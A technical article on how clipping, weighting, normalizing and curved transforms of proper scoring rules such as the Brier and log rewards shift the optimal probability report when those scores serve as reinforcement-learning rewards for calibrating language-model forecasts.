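# How Clipping, Thresholding and Normalizing Rewards Change the Honest Report under Proper Scoring Rules

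## What is a proper scoring rule, and how does it become a training reward?

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast with a number, based on the stated probability and what actually happened. Glenn Brier published the best-known one in a meteorology journal in 1950. Developers of language models now use these formulas as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many responses, each response gets a score, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the high-scoring ones. The developers want events to which the model assigns a 70% probability to happen about 70% of the time.

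A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Training code rarely uses such a score unchanged as the reward. It may clip the score, convert it to pass or fail, divide it by a batch statistic or add other rewards to it, and any of these can change which report has the highest expected reward.

### Belief, report and score

Given its information, a forecaster believes an event has probability q, and it reports a probability p. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score S(p, y) assigns a number to each pair of report and outcome, and higher is better. The forecaster expects a score of q·S(p, 1) + (1 - q)·S(p, 0).

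A simple scoring rule can reward people for misreporting their beliefs. *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of lecture notes on forecasting by Zhang and Ding, gives the example of a rule that awards p points if it snows and 1 - p points if it does not, where p is the reported probability of snow. Someone who believes there is a 60% chance of snow expects 0.52 points for reporting 60% and 0.60 points for reporting 100%, so they do best by claiming certainty. Penalizing the absolute difference between report and outcome creates the same incentive, because that penalty equals one minus this score. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) shows that the best report under this penalty is 1 if the believed probability is above one half and 0 if it is below.

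A score is proper if the honest report, p = q, is among the reports with the highest expected score, whatever q is. It is strictly proper if p = q is the only such report. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the idea at least as far back as I. J. Good in 1952. Their example of a score that is proper but not strictly proper is the zero-one score, which gives 1 point if the outcome that the forecast called more likely happens. With a belief of 0.7, reports of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all score 0.7 points on average, so we shouldn't expect training on this score to produce honest numbers.

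Two strictly proper scores do most of the work in language-model training. The Brier reward is minus the squared gap between report and outcome, -(p - y)^2. The log reward is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened: log p if the event happens, log(1 - p) if it does not. Here is what each pays a forecaster whose belief is 0.7:

| Report | Brier if it happens | Brier if it does not | Average Brier | Average log |
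|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | -0.25 | -0.25 | -0.25 | -0.69 |
| 0.7 | -0.09 | -0.49 | -0.21 | -0.61 |
| 0.9 | -0.01 | -0.81 | -0.25 | -0.76 |
| 1 | 0 | -1 | -0.30 | minus infinity |

For a report p and a belief q, the expected Brier reward is -(p - q)^2 - q(1 - q). The second term comes from the event's uncertainty, and no report can change it. The first depends only on the distance between the report and the belief, so reports of 0.5 and 0.9 earn the same expected reward when the belief is 0.7. Their expected log rewards differ, and the log reward falls without limit as a report approaches certainty in an outcome that doesn't occur.

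Published Brier scores are not always directly comparable, because papers use different signs and scales. Gneiting and Raftery sum the squared gap over every possible outcome, so for a yes-or-no event their scores are twice the size of those in the table.

### The slope form

The derivatives of the Brier and log rewards have the same form. If the forecaster raises its report p slightly, any smooth, proper score for a yes-or-no event rises by (1 - p)·w(p) per unit of increase if the event happens and falls by p·w(p) per unit if it does not, where w is a function that is never negative. For the Brier reward w is 2 everywhere, and for the log reward it is 1/(p(1 - p)). Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, state the result for losses, where lower is better, and credit it to Shuford and colleagues. The converse also holds, so a differentiable score is proper exactly when the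 same non-negative w applies to both outcomes.

The forecaster expects the gain with probability q and the loss with probability 1 - q, so the average slope is

q(1 - p)w(p) - (1 - q)p·w(p) = (q - p)·w(p).

If w is positive, the slope is positive when the report q is below the belief p and negative when q is above it. At q = p, the expected gain and loss from a small change in the report cancel. With q = p = 0.7 and the Brier reward, raising the report by 0.01 gains about 0.006 if the event happens and loses about 0.014 if it does not. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, both are about 0.0042. Under the log reward, the gain is about 0.0143 and the loss about 0.0333, and both weighted amounts are about 0.01.

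The ratio of the two slopes, (1 - p) to p, keeps the best report equal to the belief. A later step changes the best report if it multiplies the slopes by different numbers, but not if it multiplies both by the same positive number.

Some decisions depend on a probability threshold, such as taking an umbrella when the stated chance of rain passes a level you have chosen. Every proper yes-or-no score is a weighted mix of scores for such decisions, and the function w gives the weight on each threshold. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) attributes this result to Schervish. If the weight is positive almost everywhere, the score is strictly proper. The Brier reward weights all thresholds equally. The log reward puts about 25 times as much weight at 0.99 as at 0.5, so choosing it means judging that the difference between "very unlikely" and "impossible" matters a great deal.

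Properness determines where the expected score peaks but not how steeply it rises to that peak, and the steepness matters when training is short. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 news questions with five different strictly proper rewards, then tested it on 965 others. The Brier-trained and log-trained versions had almost the same mean squared error, 0.1648 and 0.1653. A reward called Beta(8,8), whose weight is concentrated around one half, did worse, at 0.1731, and left the model much less calibrated than the other four did. The slope form suggests that this happened because the Beta(8,8) weight at a report of 0.1 is under a thousandth of its weight at 0.5, so the reward gave almost no incentive to correct reports near the ends of the scale. The main comparison used only one training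 run per reward, though, so the small difference between Brier and log is little evidence about which is better.

### From score to update

A language model writes some reasoning and then its report, a number often placed between marker tags, which a program extracts from the text. Gradients don't flow from the scoring formula back through this text to the model, so training uses a policy-gradient method, which needs only the reward for each response and the probability the model assigned to it.

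In each round of training, the model samples several responses to the same prompt. Each response is called a rollout, and together they form a group. Turtel and colleagues used groups of eight. The code scores each rollout and subtracts a baseline, usually the group's average reward, to get the rollout's advantage. The optimizer then adjusts the model's weights so that the words of rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those of rollouts with a negative advantage become less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

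Take a group of four rollouts that report 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 on an event whose probability, given the model's information, is 0.7. With the Brier reward and the group mean as baseline, the advantages are:

| Report | If the event happens | If it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | -0.1225 | +0.2275 | -0.0175 |
| 0.6 | -0.0325 | +0.1175 | +0.0125 |
| 0.7 | +0.0375 | -0.0125 | +0.0225 |
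| 0.9 | +0.1175 | -0.3325 | -0.0175 |

The update favors the report of 0.9 most when the event happens and the report of 0.5 most when it does not. The honest report, 0.7, does best only on average, over many events that look alike to the model. Changing the scores before they are averaged can therefore remove the incentive to report honestly, even if the change looks harmless on each event.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward preserves the incentive to report honestly. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) compares the common choices. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a separate model to predict the reward and subtracts the prediction. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group. Subtracting the average of the whole group, including the rollout itself, multiplies the expected advantage by 1 - 1/G for a group of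 size G, so with eight rollouts the expected update is seven eighths as large and points the same way. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for events with more than two outcomes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can distort the incentive to report honestly.

### Two tasks that look alike

Papers on training calibrated models study two different tasks, and a result for one need not carry over to the other.

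In forecasting, the prompt is a question about an event, and each rollout gives a probability that it will happen. Turtel and colleagues ask, for example, whether a given report will show that US consumer prices rose at least 4% over the year. Bereket and Leskovec ask whether reducing a gene's activity will strongly affect a cell. The rollouts in a group are scored against a shared outcome, so if the event happens, y = 1 for all of them.

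The other task is answering a question and stating a confidence in the answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on questions such as those in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Each rollout gives its own answer, and y is 1 if that answer is right, so a single group can contain both values of y. The model also has some control over y because it chooses what to answer, whereas a forecaster of consumer prices has none. Training usually uses a correctness reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* adds a Brier term for the stated confidence.

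A written answer is either right or wrong, as Damani and colleagues note, so a belief between 0 and 1 reflects the limits of the predictor's information or computing time. Ye and colleagues make this precise for a model that searches news archives before it forecasts. Their information gap is the distance between the probability that all available articles would support and the probability that the articles the model found would support. Their reporting gap is the distance between the latter probability and the one the model reports. A model that searches badly but reports exactly the probability its few articles support has a large information gap and no reporting gap. Honesty, in the sense used for proper scoring rules, concerns only the reporting gap.

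### Measuring calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is perfect. To compute it, researchers sort the reports into bins (ten in most of these papers), take the absolute difference between the average report and the observed frequency in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the cases.

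ECE on its own can flatter a useless forecaster. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. Anna says 30% every day. Her ECE is 0 and her mean squared error is 0.21. Ben says 60% on 40 of the days, of which 24 turn out wet, and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 do. His ECE is also 0, but his error is only 0.15, because he can tell likely days from unlikely ones. Carla sorts the days exactly as Ben does and says 90% and 0%. Her ECE is 0.18 and her error 0.192, still better than Anna's. (Under the log reward Carla is ruined, since it rained on six days that she had called impossible.)

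Allan Murphy's 1973 decomposition separates these virtues. The mean squared error equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the average squared gap between reports and frequencies, so lower is better. It is 0 for Anna and Ben and 0.042 for Carla. Resolution measures how far the frequencies in the bins spread from the overall rate, and is 0 for Anna and 0.06 for the other two. Uncertainty, 0.21 here, depends only on the weather. A training step that makes reports overconfident, meaning nearer to 0 or 1 than the frequencies justify, worsens reliability first and may not change accuracy. In a synthetic test by Bereket and Leskovec, training methods with ECEs of 0.002 and 0.239 had the same accuracy, 75%, when a report above one half counted as a "yes".

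### Where a transform can enter

Between the model's number and the change to its weights there are many places for a transform, in roughly this order:

1. The report. Turtel and colleagues clip probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, which stops the log reward at about -6.9.
2. Unreadable responses. A rollout with no valid probability still needs a reward, and Turtel and colleagues assign -1 under the Brier reward and -8 under the log reward.
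3. The score. Code can bend it, cut it into pass or fail, or clamp it. The library documentation in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* describes an option that clamps rewards to a range, 0 to 1 unless the user changes it, and then rescales them. Brier rewards are never above 0, so that default range would turn every one of them into 0.
4. Other rewards. Ye and colleagues add penalties for badly formatted output. The widely used trainer that Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* page documents sums all rewards before normalizing them, and offers the reverse order as an option.
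5. Selection. Best-of-n methods keep the top-scoring of several samples, and NVIDIA's library can drop prompts whose rollouts all earned the same.
6. Baseline and scale. Hugging Face's trainer divides by the group's standard deviation by default. Turtel and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both left that step out.
7. The advantage. NVIDIA's library can clamp it, or overwrite it with a fixed negative value where the model made an invalid tool call.
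8. The update. PPO and GRPO limit how far one batch can move the model, which did not bias the reports in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. Some setups also penalize drift from a reference model. Turtel and colleagues omitted that penalty because it trades forecast quality against staying close to the reference.

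## Which transforms of a score keep honest reporting optimal?

Training code can multiply a proper score by any positive number and add any constant, including one that differs between outcomes, without changing which report has the highest expected score. A multiplier that differs between outcomes changes the best report. Most nonlinear transforms do too, though there are some exceptions for yes-or-no events.

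### Scaling and shifting

Suppose the reward is a·S(p, y) + b(y), where a is a positive number and b(y) depends on the outcome but not on the report. A forecaster with belief q expects

a·(expected score of p) + q·b(1) + (1 - q)·b(0).

Only the first term depends on the report p, and its positive multiplier doesn't change which p maximizes it, so the best report is still q.

Rewarding a forecaster for beating someone else adds a term to the score that depends only on the outcome. Suppose the reward is the model's Brier reward minus that of a crowd that said 0.6. The crowd scores -0.16 if the event happens and -0.36 if it does not, so subtracting its score adds 0.16 or 0.36 to the model's reward. With a belief of 0.7, a report of 0.7 now earns 0.01 on average and a report of 0.9 earns -0.03. The gap of 0.04 is the same as under the plain Brier reward. Gneiting and Raftery state that adding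 a function of the outcome to a proper score leaves it proper, provided the function has a finite average.

The correctness reward that Damani and colleagues combine with a Brier term is also a constant in this sense, because it doesn't depend on the stated confidence. The honest confidence is therefore still optimal for any given answer, though the correctness reward affects which answer is best to give.

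The added amount must not depend on the report. For example, adding a bonus of 0.1·p to the Brier reward moves the best report from q to q + 0.05. The multiplier can vary between questions, as long as the code sets it without using the outcome or the report. Honest reporting then remains optimal on each question, and training just gives some questions more weight than others.

### Weights that depend on the outcome

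Now let the multiplier depend on what happened, so that the reward is a(y)·S(p, y) with positive weights. The forecaster expects the sum over outcomes of q(y)·a(y)·S(p, y). Dividing the products a(y)·q(y) by their total gives a set of probabilities, and the expected reward is that total times the ordinary expected score of someone who believes those probabilities. Since S is strictly proper, the best report is

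p(y) = a(y)·q(y) / (sum of a·q over all outcomes).

For a yes-or-no event, the weights multiply the odds in the optimal report by a(1)/a(0). A developer whose training events happen only 10% of the time might multiply the reward by 9 whenever one happens, to balance the data. A model that believes the probability is 10% then does best by reporting 50%, because 9 × 0.1 equals 1 × 0.9. This is true for any strictly proper score.

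Economists who care most about extreme inflation or large losses might multiply each forecast's score by a weight that is large when an extreme value occurs. For density forecasts of a continuous quantity, the weighted score is improper unless the weight is constant, and the best density to report is the believed density times the weight, rescaled to integrate to 1. Brehmer and Gneiting credit this classical result to a theorem in Gneiting and Ranjan's *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (2011). For example, a forecaster who believes the probabilities of low, middling and high inflation are 10%, 80% and 10%, and who faces weights of 3, 1 and 3, should report about 21%, 57% and 21%. Gneiting and Ranjan therefore warn that an earlier test built on weighted likelihoods lets forecasters hedge by reporting something other than what they believe.

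Gneiting and Ranjan's alternative weights thresholds instead of outcomes. A forecast of a continuous quantity implies, for every threshold x, a probability that the quantity will be at most x. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the squared errors of these probabilities. Gneiting and Ranjan multiply the squared error at each threshold by a weight w(x) that doesn't depend on the outcome. The result is a sum of proper scores with fixed weights, so it stays proper and can emphasize the tails. *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* covers another approach, censoring, where the score depends on the total probability a forecast puts outside the region of interest but not on how that probability is spread.

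Weather forecasters encountered outcome weights through skill scores, which measure improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. With the Brier reward, the skill on a single day is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's squared error to the reference's. If the reference forecast is always a 30% chance of rain, its squared error is 0.49 on a wet day and 0.09 on a dry one, so dividing by it weights dry days more than five times as heavily as wet ones. By the formula above, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 50% maximizes their expected skill by reporting about 16%.

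Gneiting and Raftery call such scores generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. They also cite Murphy's 1973 result that the gain from hedging a Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. This happens because one day's outcome barely changes the divisor when the code divides by the reference's total error over, for example, 100 days. If the other 99 days contribute 0.21 each, a forecaster who believes 50% does best by reporting about 49.5%. Batch size therefore matters a lot when a divisor depends on outcomes, at least if the outcomes in the batch are independent. The rollouts in a forecasting group all share one outcome, so dividing by the group's standard deviation also acts as an outcome weight, as Ye and colleagues prove.

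### The equal-slope test

Many transforms in training code map a score x to f(x), with f strictly increasing, so for any given outcome, the report with the better score also gets the better reward. But a forecaster has to choose a report before knowing the outcome, by comparing average rewards, and f can change which report has the highest average.

Write S1(p) for the score if the event happens and S0(p) for the score if it does not. By the slope form, they change at the rates (1 - p)·w(p) and -p·w(p) as the report rises. After the transform each rate gains a factor, namely the slope of f at the score in question. The expected reward therefore changes at the rate

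[q·(1 - p)·f'(S1(p)) - (1 - q)·p·f'(S0(p))]·w(p).

At the honest report, p = q, this equals

q·(1 - q)·w(q)·[f'(S1(q)) - f'(S0(q))].

If the bracket is positive, a report a little above the belief earns more than the honest one, and if it is negative, a report a little below does. Honesty can survive for every belief only if

f'(S1(q)) = f'(S0(q)) for every q strictly between 0 and 1.

The condition is also sufficient. When both slopes equal a common value c(p), the rate becomes (q - p)·c(p)·w(p), which is the slope form of a proper score with weight c·w. The argument applies only when S is a smooth, strictly proper score with positive w and f has a slope at every score it can receive, so it doesn't cover a pass mark, which has a jump, or a clip, which has corners.

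The slope of f acts as a weight on each outcome, and that weight depends partly on the report. For example, the transform f(x) = -√(-x) turns the Brier reward -(p - y)^2 into minus the absolute error while preserving the order of scores. At a belief of 0.7, the honest report scores -0.09 or -0.49. The slope of f is 1.67 at the first score and 0.71 at the second, so the test fails. The forecaster gains by reporting more than 0.7, and the best report is 1. Other transforms move the best report toward 0.5, as happens when a forecaster is risk-averse.

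### How the Brier reward can become the log reward

It's tempting to conclude that f must be a straight line. For yes-or-no events that is false. Take

f(x) = log(1 - √(-x)).

If the event happens, the Brier reward is -(1 - p)^2. The square root of its negative is 1 - p, so f returns log p. If the event does not happen, the Brier reward is -p^2 and f returns log(1 - p). The nonlinear function f therefore turns the Brier reward into the log reward, and both are strictly proper.

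The equal-slope test confirms it. With u = √(-x), the slope of f is 1/(2u(1 - u)), which is the same at u and 1 - u. Under the honest report, u is 1 - q if the event happens and q if it does not, so the two slopes always match. At a belief of 0.7, both are 2.38.

The logarithm is only one example. Any positive slope that takes equal values at u and 1 - u passes the test, so infinitely many transforms of the Brier reward do too. These transforms generate every smooth, strictly proper score whose weight w is positive and satisfies w(p) = w(1 - p). One of these scores is the Beta(8,8) reward, which Turtel and colleagues found performed badly.

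These exceptions depend on the exact scale of the score. The table applies four transforms to the Brier reward x, for a forecaster who believes 0.7:

| Transform | Slope at x = -0.09 | Slope at x = -0.49 | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x + 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.70 |
| -√(-x) | 1.67 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| log(1 - √(-x)) | 2.38 | 2.38 | 0.70 |
| log(1 - √(-x/2)) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The last row halves the Brier reward before applying the logarithmic transform. Either step alone keeps honest reporting optimal, but together they move the best report from 0.70 to 0.87. Above a belief of about 0.77, the best report is certainty. This mistake is easy to make because definitions of the Brier score differ by a factor of two across papers. Shifting the reward before the logarithmic transform can also distort the best report.

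### Three or more outcomes

With three outcomes, the exceptions disappear. By the same reasoning as before, f must have the same slope at the honest report's score for each outcome that could occur. If the slopes differ, they weight the outcomes unequally, and the forecaster can raise the expected transformed score by moving the report slightly toward the reweighted probabilities.

The log reward is the easiest case for seeing why this forces a straight line. Let t and s be any two probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and take a third probability r small enough that t + r and s + r are both below 1. A forecaster could believe that three outcomes have probabilities t, r and the remainder, so f must have the same slope at log t and log r. The forecaster could also believe s, r and the remainder, so f must have the same slope at log s and log r, and therefore at log t and log s. Since t and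 s were arbitrary, f has the same slope everywhere and is affine, meaning f(x) = ax + b. The argument needs at least three outcomes, because with only two, a probability of t for one fixes the other at 1 - t.

For other scores the proof is similar. Two probabilities can now vary independently, so the forecaster can follow a path of reports along which the score for the first outcome stays fixed while the score for the second changes. Equal slopes then make f' constant along the path, and joining up such paths covers every score that can occur. This requires:

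- honesty to be optimal at every belief that gives all the outcomes some probability;
- f to have a slope at every score that such reports can earn;
- the score to vary smoothly with the report, with slopes that are themselves continuous;
- the expected score to curve downward in every direction at its peak.

If the scores for different outcomes lie in ranges that don't overlap, f can also be a line with the same slope but a different intercept on each range. Compared with a single line, this only adds a constant that depends on the outcome, which doesn't change the optimal report.

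The logarithmic transform log(1 - √(-x)) fails to keep honest reporting optimal when there are three outcomes. Suppose the score x is minus half the sum of squared gaps between the reported probabilities and the outcome, which matches the Brier reward above when there are two outcomes. A forecaster who believes the probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20% and reports them honestly scores -0.19, -0.39 or -0.49, depending on the outcome. The transform's slopes at these scores are 2.03, 2.13 and 2.38. Because the slopes differ, the forecaster earns slightly more on average by reporting 49%, 30% and 21%. A pipeline that used this transform and passed every check on yes-or-no questions would still distort reports on multiple-choice ones.

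A recent proposition omits the two-outcome exception. In *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025) wanted to transform a forecast score so that it agreed with the profit from decisions based on the forecast. According to their Proposition 1, a continuous transform of a strictly proper score keeps it strictly proper only if the transform is affine with a positive slope. The proposition also allows a one-to-one relabeling of the outcomes, such as forecasting the logarithm of sales instead of sales. It covers any set of real-number outcomes, including the two-outcome set {0, 1}.

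Their proof reaches the equal-slope condition and then has to show that the transform's slope is constant on an interval. This follows if a single fixed forecast can earn every score in that interval, depending on the outcome. But a fixed forecast of a yes-or-no event can earn only two scores, one for each outcome, so their claim that any strictly proper score provides such an interval on a binary problem is false.

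The log reward's infinite penalties might disqualify it as a counterexample, since the proposition asks for a transform that is finite everywhere. A counterexample without infinite penalties is h(s) = s + (2/3)·s^1.5 - s^2/2, where s is a Brier penalty between 0 and 1 and lower is better. Its slope is 1 + √s - s, which is the same at √s = q and √s = 1 - q. The function is continuous and bounded on this range, can be extended past 0 and 1 with straight lines, and keeps the score strictly proper for yes-or-no events.

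For continuous outcomes, the missing condition often holds. Shahroudi and colleagues work out the CRPS of a forecast that spreads its probability evenly between 0 and 1. The penalty is y^2 - y + 1/3 when the value y occurs, which varies continuously between 1/12 and 1/3. Their experiments also use continuous outcomes, so the gap in the proof doesn't affect them. The word "only" isn't reliable for models trained on yes-or-no questions, but the advice to stick to affine transforms is still sensible.

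### When the outcome is certain

If the forecaster is certain of the outcome, every strictly increasing transform keeps honest reporting optimal. With q = 1 the expected reward is f(S1(p)), which is highest where S1(p) is highest, at p = 1. In the same way, the best report when q = 0 is 0. This is true even of the absolute-error reward, under which a forecaster who believes 0.7 does best by reporting 1.

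A strictly increasing f can therefore stop honest reporting from being optimal, because it preserves the order of individual scores but not, in general, the order of their averages over outcomes. These averages reflect the forecaster's own uncertainty, so the problem doesn't require any randomness in the world. An arithmetic problem has a definite answer, but a model that believes its answer is right with probability 0.7 still faces two possible scores. Testing a reward transform only on questions the model can answer with certainty will reveal no problem, whatever the transform.

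### The same results in reinforcement learning

A similar problem arises in training game-playing agents. In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen et al. (2018) trained agents on Atari games, whose rewards vary enormously in size. Instead of clipping rewards, they compressed the agent's estimates of future reward with the increasing function h(z) = sign(z)·(√(|z| + 1) - 1) + 0.01z. They prove that any strictly increasing h leaves the best policy (rule for choosing actions) unchanged in a deterministic environment. When chance plays a part, their proof covers only multiplication by a positive constant, because the average of a nonlinear h generally differs from h of the average.

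Squashing can make an agent prefer the worse action even in a one-step choice. If one action gives 10 points for certain and another gives 24 or nothing with equal probability, the gamble is better, averaging 12 points. After squashing, however, the certain 10 becomes 2.42 and the gamble averages only 2.12. The method still worked in practice, with agents beating an average human on 40 of 42 games, and *Agent57* (2020), a later Atari system, used the same kind of squashing. These results are only weak evidence that squashing is safe for forecasting, where the task is to quantify uncertainty about the outcome.

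The harmless constant b(y) has a counterpart in reinforcement learning, now called potential shaping. It assigns a number to each state of the environment and adds the difference to the agent's reward whenever the agent moves from one state to another, with an adjustment for discounting. Over a whole episode these additions cancel except for an amount fixed by the starting state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as shifting every policy's value by the same amount, just as b(y) shifts every report's expected score by the same amount. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that potential shaping and positive linear transformations always preserve the best policy, and that any other change can make a worse policy look best unless one assumes more about the environment.

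*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) describes which further changes to a reward preserve the best action under extra assumptions. If the environment is known, for example, a designer can raise the reward for one consequence of an action and lower it for another, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. A designer of scores can't ensure this because the average depends on the forecaster's belief, which the designer doesn't know. Adding p·(y - 0.7) to the Brier reward leaves the average reward for every report p unchanged when the belief is 0.7, so honesty remains optimal. When the belief is 0.5, the best report falls to 0.4.

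Skalse and colleagues also restate von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical result that only positive affine transforms preserve every preference between gambles. A probability report is also a gamble, with one payoff for each outcome. Properness is a much weaker requirement than preserving every preference, because only the honest report has to remain the best and the ranking of the others may change. The Brier-to-log transform can therefore preserve properness even though it breaks the Brier reward's tie between reports of 0.5 and 0.9 at a belief of 0.7.

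Those changes in ranking can matter during training. Skalse and colleagues point out that learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not just which one is best. Early in training, a model is mostly choosing among wrong reports, and two rewards that both make the honest report optimal can still push it in different directions.

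## What do smooth curved transforms do to the report?

A concave transform of a score pulls the best report toward one half, and a convex one pushes it toward 0 or 1. Concave means that each extra point of score adds less reward as the score rises, and convex means that it adds more. Both results assume a symmetric score, which treats an event and its opposite alike, as the Brier and log rewards do.

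An honest forecaster with a belief of 0.7 expects to get the higher of its two possible scores 70% of the time. A concave transform is steepest at low scores, so it gives more weight to changes in the lower score. The forecaster then gains by moving its report slightly toward one half, which raises the lower score and reduces the higher one. A convex transform is steepest at high scores, so the forecaster gains by moving its report away from one half.

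A risk-averse person paid according to a proper score faces the same problem, because they value money along a concave curve. Winkler and Murphy showed in 1970 that risk-averse forecasters shift their reports away from 0 and 1, while risk-seeking forecasters shift theirs closer. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove the result for risk-averse forecasters for a broad class of symmetric, strictly proper scores. For any belief strictly between one half and 1, the best report lies strictly between one half and the belief, and it moves closer to one half as risk aversion grows.

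### The exponential curve

The easiest curve to work with is

f(x) = (1 - e^(-kx))/k,

where k measures risk aversion. It is concave for positive k and convex for negative k, and it approaches a straight line as k approaches 0. Its slope at a score x is e^(-kx). Under the Brier reward the two scores are -(1 - p)^2 and -p^2, so the forecaster's expected gain and loss from a small change in the report balance when

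q/(1 - q) = p/(1 - p) · e^(k(2p - 1)).

At k = 1, a report of 0.70 therefore comes from a belief of about 0.78. At k = -1, the same report comes from a belief of about 0.61. Solving in the other direction gives the best report for each belief:

| Belief | Best report, k = 1 | Best report, k = -1 | Best report, k = -3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

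Below k = -2, the best report jumps. At k = -3, a forecaster who believes 0.5 does equally well by reporting 0.07 or 0.93, and worse by reporting anything in between. If its belief rises slightly above 0.5, its best report is 0.93, so no belief leads to a report of, say, 0.8. The formula still gives one belief for each report above 0.93, but it is of little practical use there, because a model that writes whole percentages and answers 99% could believe anything from 78% to 91%.

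With the log reward, the exponential curve raises the odds to a power. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller's solution amounts to

p/(1 - p) = (q/(1 - q))^(1/(1 + k)).

For example, a belief of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. At k = 1 the forecaster reports odds of 2 to 1, or 0.67, and at k = -1/2 it reports 16 to 1, or 0.94. The formula does not apply at k = -1, because the curve is then e^x apart from a constant. Exponentiating the log reward gives the linear score from the snow example, which makes certainty the best report. Taking the logarithm of that score reverses the transform, so, as Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller observe, people whose utility is the logarithm of money would report honestly under the linear score.

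### Scale and shifts start to matter

The scale of the score matters when a curved transform is applied to it, as with the logarithmic transform of the Brier reward. Doubling the Brier reward doubles the effective k. With k set to 1, a report of 0.70 then corresponds to a belief of 0.84 instead of 0.78.

Adding a constant to the scores before transforming them can change the best report, depending on the curve. It makes no difference with the exponential, because it multiplies the slope by the same number for both outcomes. It changes the best report for many squashing functions, including the one that Pohlen and colleagues used on Atari games, which is concave for positive inputs and convex for negative ones. Brier rewards are never positive, so applying that function to them makes reports more extreme, and a forecaster who believes 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.74. If the code first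 adds 1 to all scores, so that they run from 0 to 1, the best report is about 0.68. The hyperbolic tangent, another common squashing function, has the same shape. Squashing rewards to keep them in a convenient range could therefore cause overconfidence or hedging, depending on where zero falls in the range of scores.

Shifting the reward by a different amount for each outcome changes the point that reports move toward. When a model is rewarded for beating a crowd that said 0.6, it gets exactly 0 for copying the crowd, whatever happens, so 0.6 is the safe report. A concave curve then pulls reports toward 0.6 instead of one half. With the exponential curve at k = 1, a model that believes 0.7 does best by reporting 0.67. A model whose belief is between 0.5 and 0.6 does best by reporting a higher probability than it believes, so its report is overconfident even though the transform is risk-averse.

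### Three or more outcomes

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that, with several outcomes, a risk-averse forecaster who believes outcome A is more likely than outcome B still reports A as more likely, but by a smaller factor. The best report follows the outcome-weight formula, where each outcome's weight is the slope of the curve at that outcome's score, so the weights now depend on the report.

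Individual probabilities need not move toward an equal split. In Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller's example, a forecaster with the log reward and k = 1 believes three outcomes have probabilities of 30%, 5% and 65%. The best report is about 35%, 14% and 51%, so the first number rises from below one third to above it.

This can reverse a decision. Suppose a project pays off under outcomes A and B but not C. A forecaster who considers all three equally likely reports a 67% chance of a payoff, which matches their belief. A second forecaster gives A a 68% chance, B none and C 32%, but with the log reward and k = 1 reports a 59% chance of a payoff. Anyone who takes both reports at face value will favor the project more after the first, even though the second forecaster thinks a payoff is slightly more likely. Yes-or-no questions can't produce this reversal, because the report on such a question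 always rises with the belief.

The report also depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. The forecaster who considers three outcomes equally likely honestly reports 33% for each when asked about all three, but reports 41% for A when asked only whether A will happen.

### Scores for risk-averse forecasters

A designer who knows the curve can apply its inverse to the score first, so that the forecaster's curve cancels the inverse and leaves the original proper score. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller note that Savage called this "paying in utiles" in 1971. They also point out that the method is unreliable, because experimenters measure people's risk aversion with error and a person's mood can change it.

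Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, work out the exponential case in full. A payment rule t is proper for a forecaster with risk aversion k exactly when -e^(-kt) is an ordinary proper score, whatever the number of outcomes. For example, any proper score s that lies between 0 and 1 gives such a rule:

t = -(1/k)·log(1 - s + s·e^(-k)).

The corrected reward also stays between 0 and 1. Under the Brier reward plus 1, an honest report of 0.7 receives 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it does not. The corrected rewards at k = 1 are 0.86 and 0.39.

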